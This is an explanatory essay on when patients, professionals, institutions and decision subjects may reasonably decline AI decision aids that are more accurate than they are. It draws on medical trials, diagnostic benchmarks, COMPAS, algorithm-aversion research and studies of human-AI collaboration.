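# When people may reasonably decline AI decision aids that would improve their decisions

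## What it means to decline a better decision aid

A decision aid is a system that predicts, scores or recommends for a person who makes the final decision. Doctors use them to read scans, courts use them to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and many people now ask chatbots for advice on their own choices. Some aids are more accurate than the people they advise. People still decline them, and may not always be wrong to do so. The dispute is partly about evidence, because an accurate aid may not improve decisions once a person is using it, and partly about what a person or public body may reasonably put ahead of accuracy.

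Suppose a woman in her sixties has advanced osteoarthritis of the knee. She can have a knee replacement or continue with physiotherapy, exercise and weight loss. Many patients improve greatly after a replacement, but about one in five get no meaningful benefit. Her surgeon offers to use a model that forecasts how patients like her fare after the operation, but she says she would rather not see the forecast.

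The aid in this example exists. Jayakumar, Rathouz and colleagues tested it at an orthopaedic clinic in Austin, Texas (*Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care*, 2025). It uses the patient's age, sex, body mass index, smoking, other illnesses, X-ray grade, questionnaire scores for knee function and mental health, and hospital visits over the past year. Its developers trained the model on data from more than 700,000 people who had had the operation. It estimates the chance that surgery will bring a noticeable improvement, the chance that it will leave her no better or worse off, and the rate of serious complications such as joint infection. In a separate part of the tool, she records how much lasting pain relief she wants, whether she is ready to take time off to recover, and how much surgical risk she accepts. The forecasts are decent but far from perfect. Given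 one patient who benefited from surgery and one who did not, the model ranks the first higher about 77 times in 100, compared with 50 for guessing.

The clinic randomly assigned 101 patients to the full tool and 100 to its educational material alone. Patients with the full tool scored 84 out of 100 on a questionnaire about how well they had reached their decision, against 71 for the others. Six to nine months later they reported less regret, and 91% had received the treatment they preferred, against 76%. Their knees were also much better, which is surprising because the trial found no clear difference in how many patients in each group had surgery. Jayakumar and colleagues suggest that the tool left patients more engaged and better prepared for whatever came next. The evidence for such a large effect is weak, because it comes from one trial at one clinic where everyone knew who had the tool.

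The trial also leaves open whether the model predicts better than an experienced surgeon, because the comparison group had no forecast. Suppose the model predicts better than both the surgeon and the patient herself. Refusing it would then make her decision worse, at least on average, and she would need a reason to accept that.

She and the surgeon decide what happens to her knee, and they could read the model's forecast and do the opposite. An automated decision, by contrast, takes effect without a person exercising judgement on the case. An insurer could build one from the same model by having its software refuse payment whenever the predicted benefit fell below some threshold. The difference is in how people use the model, which can be hard to see from outside. The public schools in Washington, D.C., scored teachers with an algorithmic tool called IMPACT. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2020),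 in *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons*, recount that the schools fired teachers in roughly the bottom 2% of scores in 2010 and roughly the bottom 5% the year after. If no one reviewed the teachers individually, those were automated decisions, even if a person signed the letters. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* observes that ethicists often make a "human in the loop" a condition of using such systems in medicine. A human who only passes the output along does not meet that condition in any useful sense.

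### How good the aids are, and how many people use them

In medical diagnosis, it is now realistic to suppose that an aid outperforms the person using it, which was a stretch in most fields a few years ago. On 22 October 2026, the journal *Science* published a study of a Microsoft diagnostic system. *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (The Express Tribune, 2026) describes how the system chooses questions about the patient's history, orders tests based on the answers, and revises its working diagnosis as results come in. *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) reports that the system was right 83% of the time on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while general physicians were right 36% of the time with textbooks and the internet and 22% without them. It also reports that on records of emergency admissions, the system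 was right 80% of the time and the doctors 47%.

The comparison somewhat overstates the AI's advantage, because the doctors in the study were generalists and hospitals send cases this difficult to specialists or teams, an objection 박 cites from the technology site TechCrunch. A test in a working emergency department, at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, has yet to be done. But a study from Beth Israel and Harvard Medical School, published in the spring, found a similar result. An OpenAI model reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of emergency cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026).

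Accounts differ on how well AI handles decisions that follow a diagnosis. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that the same OpenAI model excelled at decisions about how to manage a patient's care, while The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) says doctors are better at weighing treatment options. The woman with the bad knee already has her diagnosis and is choosing between treatments, so the premise that the aid would improve her decision is less secure than it would be for someone with an unexplained fever.

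OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. Most of them are presumably not consulting anything as carefully tested as the knee model. Still, much of the world can now get an AI opinion on a hard choice within seconds, and going without one is increasingly deliberate.

### Four people who might refuse

The knee patient is deciding about her own life. Three other people who could decline the same kind of system are in quite different positions.

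An emergency doctor who diagnoses without consulting the model is a professional deciding for someone else. A health service that keeps a model out of its hospitals is an institution choosing its procedures. NICE, which assesses treatments for the British National Health Service, faced such a choice in October 2026 over five AI tools that help find prostate cancer on MRI scans. Pharmaphorum's *Five AI tools to spot prostate cancer backed for NHS use* reports that NICE backed temporary use while more evidence is collected. The fourth case is the decision subject, the person someone else is deciding about, who may want a human to decide.

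Eric Loomis was in that fourth position. He pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to crimes related to a drive-by shooting, and the judge sentenced him in the maximum range after consulting a risk score from a proprietary tool, COMPAS. Rubel and colleagues concede that his sentence may well have been the same without the score. Racial bias was not his grievance either, since he is white and the tool appears to disadvantage black defendants. They argue that the court still wronged him because he could not understand how the tool had rated him and use that understanding to make his case.

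A reason that serves one of these four may be useless to another. "I would rather work this out for myself" is a serious reason for the knee patient, since the pain, the risk and the months of recovery are all hers. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* cites Schuck for the general principle that the right to autonomy is stronger the more a choice concerns a person's own projects and the less it directly affects others. The same reason is close to worthless for the emergency doctor whose feverish patient may have sepsis, because the patient bears the consequences of the doctor's choice. (The doctor might have a better reason, such as keeping in practice so as to catch the model's mistakes, but that one is about patients.) It hardly makes sense for a hospital board, which has no life of its own to direct. Loomis could not give this reason at all, because the sentence was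 never his to decide and he could only ask the court to decide it in a different way.

"We do not yet know how well it works here" is a good reason for NICE to decline a decision aid, because NICE sets procedure for a great many patients and can arrange to find out. It is a weaker reason for a patient who has to choose this month and cannot run a trial, and whose alternative to an uncertain forecast is usually a vaguer one.

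One person can also have two of these roles at once. The knee patient decides about her treatment, but she is a decision subject when a clinician reads her X-ray. She might welcome a model when she is in one role and object to it when she is in the other.

### What a refusal can protect

Decision quality is how well decisions reach their stated goal, and researchers usually measure it by error rate or outcome. A clinic that finds 90 of every 100 tumours decides better than one that finds 80, if both raise the same number of false alarms. The questionnaire in the knee trial instead measured whether patients felt that they had a choice and that someone had gone through the pros and cons with them. Whether an aid improves decisions also depends on which goal is stated. The schools in Washington wanted to find ineffective teachers, but a large part of the IMPACT score came from pupils' test results.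 Rubel and colleagues cite the American Statistical Association's warning that teachers account for only about 1% to 14% of the variation in such results. An official could have refused to use IMPACT without appealing to autonomy or any other rival value, because there is little reason to think it identified ineffective teachers well. Such a refusal is easy to defend, whereas it is difficult to justify declining an aid that one accepts is better.

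Autonomy is directing one's own life by one's own judgement and values. The knee patient exercises it when she decides that being able to garden again is worth a risk of infection. The book chapter *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility* distinguishes local autonomy, over a particular matter, from global autonomy, over one's life as a whole. It gives the example of a woman whose employer keeps giving her projects she dislikes but who runs the rest of her life much as she pleases. Similarly, a patient who takes a model's advice about her knee gives up at most some local autonomy, and a working knee may well increase her global autonomy. Still, on some questions deciding for oneself can matter more than deciding correctly, as the legal philosopher Joseph Raz held.

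Power over others is legitimate if it is morally permissible to hold and use it, whether or not the public considers it legitimate. If an official sets fines by whim, the fines are illegitimate even if residents happily re-elect the official.

A person who is accountable for a decision can be identified, can give reasons for it, and can be challenged and sanctioned over it. A surgeon who operates on the wrong knee can be identified, has to explain what happened, and can lose their licence. Rubel and colleagues use the term "agency laundering" for one way people escape accountability, which is to distance themselves from a morally suspect act by attributing the decision to an algorithm.

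A system is opaque when the people concerned cannot learn how it reaches its outputs, whether because its owner keeps this secret, because it is too complex to follow, or because its inner workings cannot be translated into human reasons. A defendant faces the first kind of opacity when a company will not disclose how it calculated his risk score. Unlike the other items on this list, opacity is a feature of systems rather than something a refusal protects, so anyone who objects to it must also say why the person needs to know how the system works. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* collects the answers philosophers have given. People may need explanations to argue their own case, to make the power over them legitimate, to remain autonomous, or to share in medical decisions, and the paper adds the needs of whoever has to act on the output. In *Explainability,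 Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Da Silva (2023) notes the common reply that human medical decisions are often opaque too. A patient who turns down an opaque model in favour of a surgeon's hunch may therefore gain little transparency.

### Explaining a refusal and justifying it

Explaining what caused someone to refuse a decision aid is different from justifying the refusal, which requires showing that there was good enough reason for it. Psychologists have done a good deal to explain such refusals in their research on algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgement over an algorithm's even though the algorithm generally performs better.

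Worse outcomes among people who decline a decision aid do not show that the aid would have improved their decisions. Jayakumar and colleagues mention earlier research in which patients with bad hips or knees who declined decision aids tended to opt for surgery, and had worse symptoms and a worse quality of life afterwards. These patients may have declined because severe pain had already led them to settle on surgery, and may have done worse afterwards because they were worse to begin with.

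A person can also be right to decline an aid but do so for a bad reason. Imagine a judge who ignores COMPAS scores at sentencing out of dislike for computers. The dislike explains the refusal but doesn't justify it. The judge was still right to ignore the scores, because the company behind COMPAS specifically warned against using it for sentencing.

Having a right to refuse is different from having a good reason to refuse. *Should we have a right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning* (2020) defends a limited right for patients to keep AI out of both, based on autonomy and social pluralism. It argues that this right shouldn't depend on whether the refusal is rational, because someone would then have to judge each patient's ideology or religion. On that account, the knee patient may be fully entitled to ignore the forecast and still be making a mistake.

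Most of the reasons in this debate are pro tanto reasons, meaning that they count for something but other considerations can outweigh them. *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility*, for example, holds that interfering with a person's decisions limits their autonomy but may still be justifiable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the forecast would raise the knee patient's chance of picking the right treatment from 70% to 72%. Her wish to decide unaided could reasonably outweigh that gain. If the forecast would instead raise her chance from 50% to 90%, her wish would be just as strong but would probably be outweighed. Accuracy is a pro tanto reason too, so proof that an aid is better does not by itself show that anyone must use it. That also depends on how much better the aid is, what the refusal protects, and whether the person refusing is the one who bears the consequences.

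## The case that refusing a better aid is a mistake

Researchers have compared expert judgement with statistical rules for about seventy years, and the rules have usually done better. In the 1950s the psychologist Paul Meehl contrasted "clinical prediction", in which a professional uses training and intuition to forecast how a patient will behave, with "statistical prediction", in which a table or formula combines recorded facts. Woods recounts in *Robophobia* that the statistical method repeatedly did better, and that large meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, later confirmed this across a range of fields. Doctors mostly went on trusting their intuitions despite this evidence.

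Part of the explanation is that people are inconsistent. A psychiatrist may rate the same file differently on Monday morning and Friday afternoon, while a formula will give it the same rating both times. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) lists this "noise" among the human failings that algorithms can avoid, along with bias, poor recall and miscalculation.

Bail decisions became a well-known modern test. A judge has to decide whether a defendant goes home before trial or waits in jail, which depends largely on a forecast of what the defendant would do if released. Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges' decisions with machine predictions in 2018. Sunstein and Gaffe also cite research by Angelova and colleagues in which algorithms outperformed 90% of judges but did worse than the top 10%. These comparisons are difficult because nobody learns whether a jailed defendant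 would have fled, so researchers have to estimate it from similar defendants who were released.

### Current systems against doctors

Medicine offers a cleaner test, because the patient's actual condition usually becomes known. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the Microsoft study already described, explains the comparison with doctors. A doctor or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model has the full case file and releases a finding only on request. If the file doesn't mention a requested test, this model invents a plausible result, since giving none would hint that the test wouldn't help. Another model grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 counts as correct because treatment would stay largely the same.

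In this earlier version of the study, physicians with a median of 12 years' experience diagnosed 20% of cases correctly, and their visits and tests cost an average of $2,963 per case. OpenAI's o3 model, used on its own, diagnosed 78.6% correctly at an average cost of $7,850. Microsoft's system, running on o3, diagnosed 79.9% correctly at $2,397. Most of the accuracy therefore came from an ordinary commercial model, and Microsoft's additions mainly saved money. Someone who declines to consult a chatbot could miss much of the benefit, although a worried patient will not describe symptoms as neatly as they are presented in the benchmark.

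A language model graded the diagnoses, so readers may doubt the grades. Microsoft's own physicians regraded 112 of the diagnoses and disagreed with the model on five, and in four of those five they thought it had been too strict.

字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) describes a case from the newer version. The patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and tooth loss. GPT-5 on its own investigated nerve disease and missed the cause. In Microsoft's system, one model plays five doctors, including one assigned to challenge the leading diagnosis. The system linked the gum and tooth problems to an old gastric bypass and a diet with hardly any fruit, ordered a vitamin C test, and diagnosed scurvy.

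Few patients have scurvy, so results on ordinary cases matter more for most refusals. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared physicians with five AI systems on 150 primary-care cases. Physicians' answers were rated "poor" or "very poor" in 20.7% of cases, compared with 4.7% for the best system, Opus, and 14.0% for the worst, Gemini. On an exploratory 100-point scale for the choice of initial treatment, Opus scored 86.6, Gemini 62.9 and the physicians 61.2. This is some evidence that AI's advantage extends beyond diagnosis to treatment, where accounts had differed. The size of the advantage depends heavily on the aid, since a doctor who declined Gemini's advice on treatment would have lost very little.

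Some recent evidence is less favorable. M3 Global Research describes a 2026 study by Rao and colleagues in which language models tended to settle on a diagnosis too early when several were possible. They concluded that the models were not ready to make clinical decisions autonomously, but a doctor could accept that and still consult a model. A more serious limitation is that the Microsoft study was a simulation and, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes, did not establish what happens to patients.

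### Five sources of algorithm aversion

A better aid would help people reach their goal, such as the right diagnosis, more often. Refusing it therefore means more wrong diagnoses, and is a mistake unless the refusal achieves something that justifies the extra errors. Sunstein and Gaffe apply this criticism only where algorithms generally outperform people. Where nobody knows which does better, preferring the human may or may not be a mistake, and where people do better, it seems sensible. Sunstein and Gaffe identify five main mechanisms behind algorithm aversion, only some of which could provide a reason to refuse.

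A desire for agency can be a good reason to decline a decision aid. Someone planning a holiday may enjoy the planning, and someone choosing investments may want to learn from their mistakes. People will give up money to choose for themselves, a sacrifice known as the control premium. But the desire can also rest on the mistaken assumption that people must know best what is best for them. And agency is a reason to decline only when the alternative to the algorithm is one's own judgement, so it doesn't apply to a patient who wants the doctor to decide without a model.

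Moral or emotional unease is harder to classify. Many people dislike the idea of an algorithm deciding who gets asylum or who goes to prison. This may be a considered view about what people owe one another, or a gut reaction. The unease becomes a reason to decline the aid only when someone can say what is wrong with the algorithm's involvement apart from its errors. Sunstein and Gaffe point out that if aversion is strongest in the gravest decisions, people will turn down better aids where mistakes do the most harm.

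An expert's claim to unique knowledge is factual, so it can be checked. A cardiologist with twenty years' practice may reasonably expect to outperform the model and still be wrong, or may avoid finding out because the answer would be unpleasant. Sometimes the expert is right. Sunstein and Gaffe describe IT support staff who overrode an algorithm because they foresaw knock-on damage to their company's other systems. A judge could likewise be in the top 10% in bail decisions. But most judges are not, and confidence is a poor way to tell, so a judge who claims unique knowledge should be able to support the claim with a record of past forecasts.

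Not knowing why an algorithm works is a weak reason to decline it once its results are known. Sunstein and Gaffe give the example of an algorithm that predicts which jokes a person will find funny better than that person's friends and family do. People distrust it because it cannot "understand humor", and become more willing to use it when they learn how it matches their tastes with those of many others. They were initially mistaken about how well the algorithm predicted. If nobody had tested it, not understanding it would be a fair reason for caution. Explaining an algorithm can also backfire, because people who think they understand it may overrule it more often.

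The remaining mechanism is that people forgive a person's mistakes more readily than an algorithm's, which is mostly an error. They return to a doctor who has misdiagnosed them but drop an algorithm after one bad answer. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) summarises the classic experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues (2015). Participants watched an algorithm or a person make forecasts, such as how well MBA students would do, then chose which to rely on. Those who had seen the algorithm make mistakes became much less likely to choose it, even when it had outperformed the person. One sensible reason for this is that an early mistake may reveal a defect that the algorithm will repeat everywhere it is used. After hundreds of forecasts, though, the algorithm's record already includes the effect of such defects, so one more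 mistake reveals little.

Tariq and colleagues then tested whether people object to the algorithm itself or to its being the unusual choice. They gave 594 Americans a story about college admissions in which either a human officer or an algorithm reviewed 100 former students' applications and had to identify the 30 students who had failed to graduate. In both versions, the officer or algorithm missed 16 of the 30. Some participants read that human officers were the normal method, in use at the college for ten years and at about 85% of colleges. Others read the same about algorithms.

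| Normal method in the story | Who missed the 16 students | Seriousness of the error (1 to 6) | Participants who still recommended that method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human officer | Human officer | 4.23 | 55% |
| Human officer | Algorithm | 5.01 | 11% |
| Algorithm | Human officer | 4.60 | 18% |
| Algorithm | Algorithm | 4.91 | 19% |

When officers were the norm, participants judged the algorithm much more harshly than officers for the same error. When algorithms were the norm, the gap shrank by more than half, and participants were about equally unwilling to recommend either after it had failed. A second study, with 605 people and a story about faulty loudspeakers, found a similar pattern in how harshly people judged the errors. Some of the preference for the normal method may be sensible, because the story mentioned that the alternative would take time and money to set up. But that cannot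 explain why missing the same 16 students seemed a worse error when an algorithm did it. The participants were recruited online and judged invented cases, and people with a real stake might react differently.

### From a costly bias to a duty to automate

Woods treats these reactions as one widespread bias, which he calls robophobia. He thinks people should ask whether an algorithm outperforms the current method, but they ask whether it has flaws instead. After an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the governor of Arizona shut the programme down. Crashes with human drivers killed 1,010 people on Arizona's roads that year, and the governor announced no comparable change. Amazon dropped a hiring tool after reports that it favoured men, although Woods found no evidence in the coverage that it was worse than the recruiters it would have replaced.

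Woods considers the usual explanations for this bias and finds that none justifies it. Algorithms may be opaque, but so are officials who refuse visas without giving reasons. He takes this comparison partly from Aziz Huq, who criticizes the idea of a right to a human decision. Some people seem to accept that the algorithm is better on average but gamble that a human will get their own case exactly right.

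Woods's evidence is uneven. He cites Tesla's figures of one crash per 3.34 million miles with its semi-autonomous features on, against one per 492,000 miles for American driving generally. But a person is still at the wheel of those Teslas, and drivers probably switch the features on where driving is easiest. Woods also accepts three grounds for wariness: an algorithm can improve the average while making things worse for a group that is already badly off, it can make people dependent on a powerful company, and people sometimes trust machines too much. The first two may be reasons to refuse even an aid that works.

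In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) argues for a right to demand AI, and a duty to deploy it, where it outperforms people. Existing law already holds those who owe others a duty of care to current safety standards, and it treats consistency and effectiveness as values in government. She argues that if AI has become the safer or fairer method, the law should sometimes require it and even forbid human intervention. There is a precedent in aviation, where aircraft may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is flying. Lobel wants regulators to compare people and machines on performance, reach, opacity, how easily failures can be detected, prospects for improvement, and liability.

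This argument is strong against anyone responsible for other people's safety. An airline could not defend hand-flying in tight airspace by saying that its pilots enjoy it. The argument is weak against the knee patient, who has no duty to choose her own treatment well. A legal duty also needs better evidence than a recommendation does, and Lobel's evidence is sometimes weak. She holds that tools like COMPAS reduce racial bias overall, whereas Woods, who is on her side, says only that it is unclear whether COMPAS is more biased than the people it replaces.

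### Whether human failings favour machines

Both arguments rely on the claim that people decide badly. Solove and Matsumi, in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, call this the "Awful Human Argument" and reply that judges' bias and fatigue do not show that an algorithm would do better. It may have learned bias from records made by biased people, and it would apply that bias to every case. They also argue that an algorithm does a different job from a person because it favours what can be counted, so handing it a decision can change what the decision is about.

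Their best point is about accuracy. Unlike the question of whether a defendant committed the crime, the question of how long the sentence should be has no correct answer, because it depends on what punishment is for. An algorithm can forecast reoffending, but it cannot determine how much the forecast should count. Even the forecast is hard to check, because the sentence affects whether the person reoffends. If a judge gives a man a long sentence because of a high score, and he leaves prison with no job and worse friends, his next offence does not show that the score was right.

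This reply works well for sentencing but poorly for scurvy. When people agree on the goal and can later check the answer, human error rates are good evidence for using the aid, provided that someone has measured the aid's error rate on the same cases. Solove and Matsumi are less convincing when they suggest that inconsistent human bias does less harm than consistent bias. A defendant with a prejudiced judge is not helped by the fairness of other judges. Their claim that algorithms miss what is hard to quantify also fits risk scores better than current language models, which can read a letter from a defendant's employer. But a model's ability to read such evidence does not resolve the disagreement over what punishment is for.

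### Counting the cost of a refusal

In an invented example, someone makes 1,000 decisions a year and gets 10% of them wrong. An aid would lower the error rate to 7%, so refusing it would lead to (0.10 − 0.07) × 1,000 = 30 extra errors a year. If each error costs £50, the expected loss is £1,500 a year.

Suppose a retired woman buys 1,000 second-hand books a year to resell. She could check prices with an app, but she loves relying on her own judgement at book fairs. Doing without the app costs her £1,500 a year. She is paying that for a hobby, and if she can afford it, nobody else has grounds to object.

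Now suppose she is a tax adviser with 1,000 clients, and she declines the aid because she enjoys working unaided. The loss is still £1,500, but her clients pay it. That averages only £1.50 each, but about 30 clients lose £50 and the rest lose nothing. Her enjoyment does not compensate those 30. She could put this right by telling clients about the difference and charging £5 less, and many would accept. If each error cost £5,000, the average loss would be £150 per client, and she would need to offer a much larger discount.

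Some clients can also be worse off even when the net figure improves. Suppose 900 of the clients are employees and 100 are recent immigrants with income from abroad. Without the aid, the adviser makes 90 errors among the employees and 10 among the immigrants. With it, she makes 50 and 20. The total falls from 100 to 70, but the error rate for immigrants doubles from 10% to 20%. This is the unequal effect that worries Woods, and it would justify declining the aid for those 100 clients while using it for the other 900.

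These cases suggest a working test for any refusal:

- **Expected loss.** Multiply the number of decisions by the difference in error rates and by the cost of an error, then subtract what the aid itself costs. The relevant error rate is that of the person using the aid, which may differ from the aid's own.
- **Value protected.** Name what the refusal secures, and ask whether it would still matter to someone who accepted that the aid is better.
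- **Who bears the loss.** Find out whether the people who pay for the extra errors are the ones who get the benefit of the refusal, or have agreed to pay.

The bookseller passes, but the tax adviser fails if she is protecting only her own enjoyment. She might pass if the aid sent her clients' financial records to a company they distrust, because her refusal would then protect her clients.

### What the sum leaves out

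Some objections to an aid hold however much it would save. Suppose the tax adviser could reach the 7% error rate only by reading her clients' private emails without asking. The average client would be £1.50 better off, but she still may not read them. Counting the loss of privacy as a cost of £1 per client would give the wrong answer, because it would permit her to read the emails whenever the savings exceeded £1. Her clients' right to privacy limits the means she may use to save them money.

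Legitimacy complicates this argument for a similar reason. A retired accountant might assess his neighbours' taxes more accurately than the tax office does, but his accuracy does not give him the power to tax them. If a public body lacks the authority to decide something, or to decide it in a particular way, a lower error rate does not make up for that.

Even values that could be included in a calculation tend to get too little weight in practice because, unlike most other things, error rates come with numbers. Solove and Matsumi quote the legal scholar Laurence Tribe's warning that "readily quantifiable variables" could "dwarf those that are harder to measure".

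People who refuse an aid to protect a right must still account for the errors that result, because an error can violate a right too. Suppose a court declines an aid so that defendants can understand and contest how it assesses them, and as a result jails 30 more people in every 1,000 who would have returned for trial without trouble. Those 30 people have lost their liberty for nothing, and their complaint is at least as serious as that of someone who can't understand a score. The court would have to explain why the right to a process that defendants can contest should come before the right not to be jailed needlessly, and whether it could have respected both by using an aid that defendants can understand.

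## When a more accurate aid does not make for better decisions

How much people lose by declining an aid depends on how well they would decide with it, but published accuracy figures usually measure only how often the model alone correctly predicts what it was trained to predict. A hospital could buy a very accurate model and still make bad decisions because the model predicts the wrong thing or doctors use it poorly. Over the years, the doctors may also lose the ability to manage without it. If every hospital buys the same model, its mistakes will affect the same patients wherever they go.

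People who decline an aid for these reasons doubt that it would improve their decisions. They are sometimes right, but the evidence more often favours changing how people use an aid than doing without it.

### Predicting the wrong thing

A predictive model learns from past cases, and its developers have to choose which recorded fact about those cases it should predict, known as the target variable. Suppose a university wants to admit students who will do well. Its records don't measure "doing well" directly, so the developers pick the nearest thing they have, such as average grades. The model then learns which facts about past applicants best predicted their grades, and how much weight to give each one. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* uses this example to show that ranking applicants by predicted grades favours those who will take easy classes. Admissions staff who judge applicants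 themselves can also consider need, character or unusual experience, but a model can only serve those aims if its developers somehow build them into the target.

Developers often settle for whatever data is easy to get. Nobody has a full record of who commits crimes, so crime models often predict arrests instead, even though many crimes never come to light and the police choose whom to arrest for those that do. Even a perfect forecast of crime might not help the police much in reducing it. To do that, they need to know where a patrol would deter crime, and they would have to run experiments to find out.

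In the best-known case, an American health system used an algorithm to pick patients for a programme of extra care. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that the algorithm underestimated how much black patients would benefit. The developers had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's healthcare, apparently assuming that cost was a fair measure of need. But black patients' care cost less than that of equally ill patients of other races, because of racial differences in how much care people seek and receive.

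A hypothetical example shows why more accuracy would not have helped. Two women have equally severe diabetes. One woman's care will cost $12,000 next year, while the other's will cost $7,000 because the nearest clinic is an hour away and she misses appointments. A model that predicts both costs to the dollar will still select the first woman for the extra care.

A hospital that discovers this should stop choosing patients by that score. It could ask the developers to retrain the model on a measure of health, and still use the old score to plan its budget. However, *When is automated decision making legitimate?* points out that the health system may have wanted to cut costs all along. In that case the target matched its aim, and patients should object to the aim itself.

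People also use poor proxies when they decide without models. The same chapter describes research by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang on housing authorities' rules for allocating assistance. The authorities put veterans ahead of households especially burdened by rent, although helping those households seems closer to the policy's purpose, and the reasons are hard to reconstruct afterwards. By contrast, a model's target is explicit, so outsiders who learn what it is can criticise it. A bad target is therefore a strong reason to refuse a particular model but a weak reason to prefer human judgement in general.

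The mismatch is milder for the knee patient. The model forecasts a noticeable improvement, but she may care mainly about being able to kneel in the garden. That gives her reason to ask her surgeon how closely such an improvement is linked to being able to kneel, but little reason to ignore the forecast.

### When nobody can check the answer

Choosing a target is hardest when nobody can tell afterwards whether a decision was right. AI systems have also improved more slowly on such questions. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on open-ended tasks and on verifiable ones, where success is easy to check. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but when they had frontier AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

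METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found a similar gap when it updated its measure of how long a task AI can complete. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Part of the explanation is that developers train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success. This works well in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or takes years to show.

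These tests mostly concerned AI research, so they are only indirect evidence of how well a chatbot can judge whether someone should change career or move a parent into a care home. Someone who declines a chatbot's verdict on such a question can fairly say that nobody has shown it would decide better than they would. They would have less excuse for refusing its help with the parts that can be checked, such as what the care home would cost over five years or how a career change would affect their pension.

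Surgeons can test a forecast of whether a patient's pain will improve after knee surgery by checking whether it did, but nobody can look up whether the improvement was worth the months of recovery.

### People and AI together

Even when an aid has a good target, the quality of decisions depends largely on how people use its advice. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. It expressed the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

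People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

Someone who would otherwise decide alone has no reason to decline an aid just because they would be less accurate with it than the AI is by itself. In one experiment, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time. Refusing the help would have lowered a participant's accuracy by 14 percentage points. Keeping the final say lowered it by only 4, compared with letting the AI decide. If accuracy were all that mattered, that 4-point gap would be a reason to automate the decision.

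The same researchers also had people identify birds. People alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. Across the experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. If so, a cardiologist who outperforms a model should still consult it.

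Newer evidence is less encouraging on that point. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). But people who were stronger than the AI did not clearly gain from its help this time. The second comparison uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

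Trials with doctors mostly fit the general pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several of them. In an early trial, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In a later trial, doctors with GPT-4 managed patients' care better but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved diagnosis whether doctors saw its opinion before or after forming their own, but doctors with AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

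In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors in dermatology to answer questions alone, then showed them an AI system's answer with its sources and let them revise. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

The sources improved doctors' decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong. When the doctor was wrong and the AI was right, the doctor switched 77% of the time if a source seemed to support the AI, and 34% of the time otherwise. When the doctor was right and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in only 8 of 23 cases if a source seemed to support the AI, and in 23 of 25 otherwise. These case counts are small, but they suggest that telling doctors to check the references is a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

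### When the aid makes people worse

These averages don't rule out aids that make people's decisions worse. Stefan Buijsman of TU Delft argues in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that a model's accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of final decisions, because people and procedures affect how its output is used. In one study he describes, participants judged hotel reviews on their own, then saw the answers of an AI that was right 86% of the time. Although they were paid for correct answers, they scored 53.9%, slightly below the 55.5% of people who had no AI, because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements.

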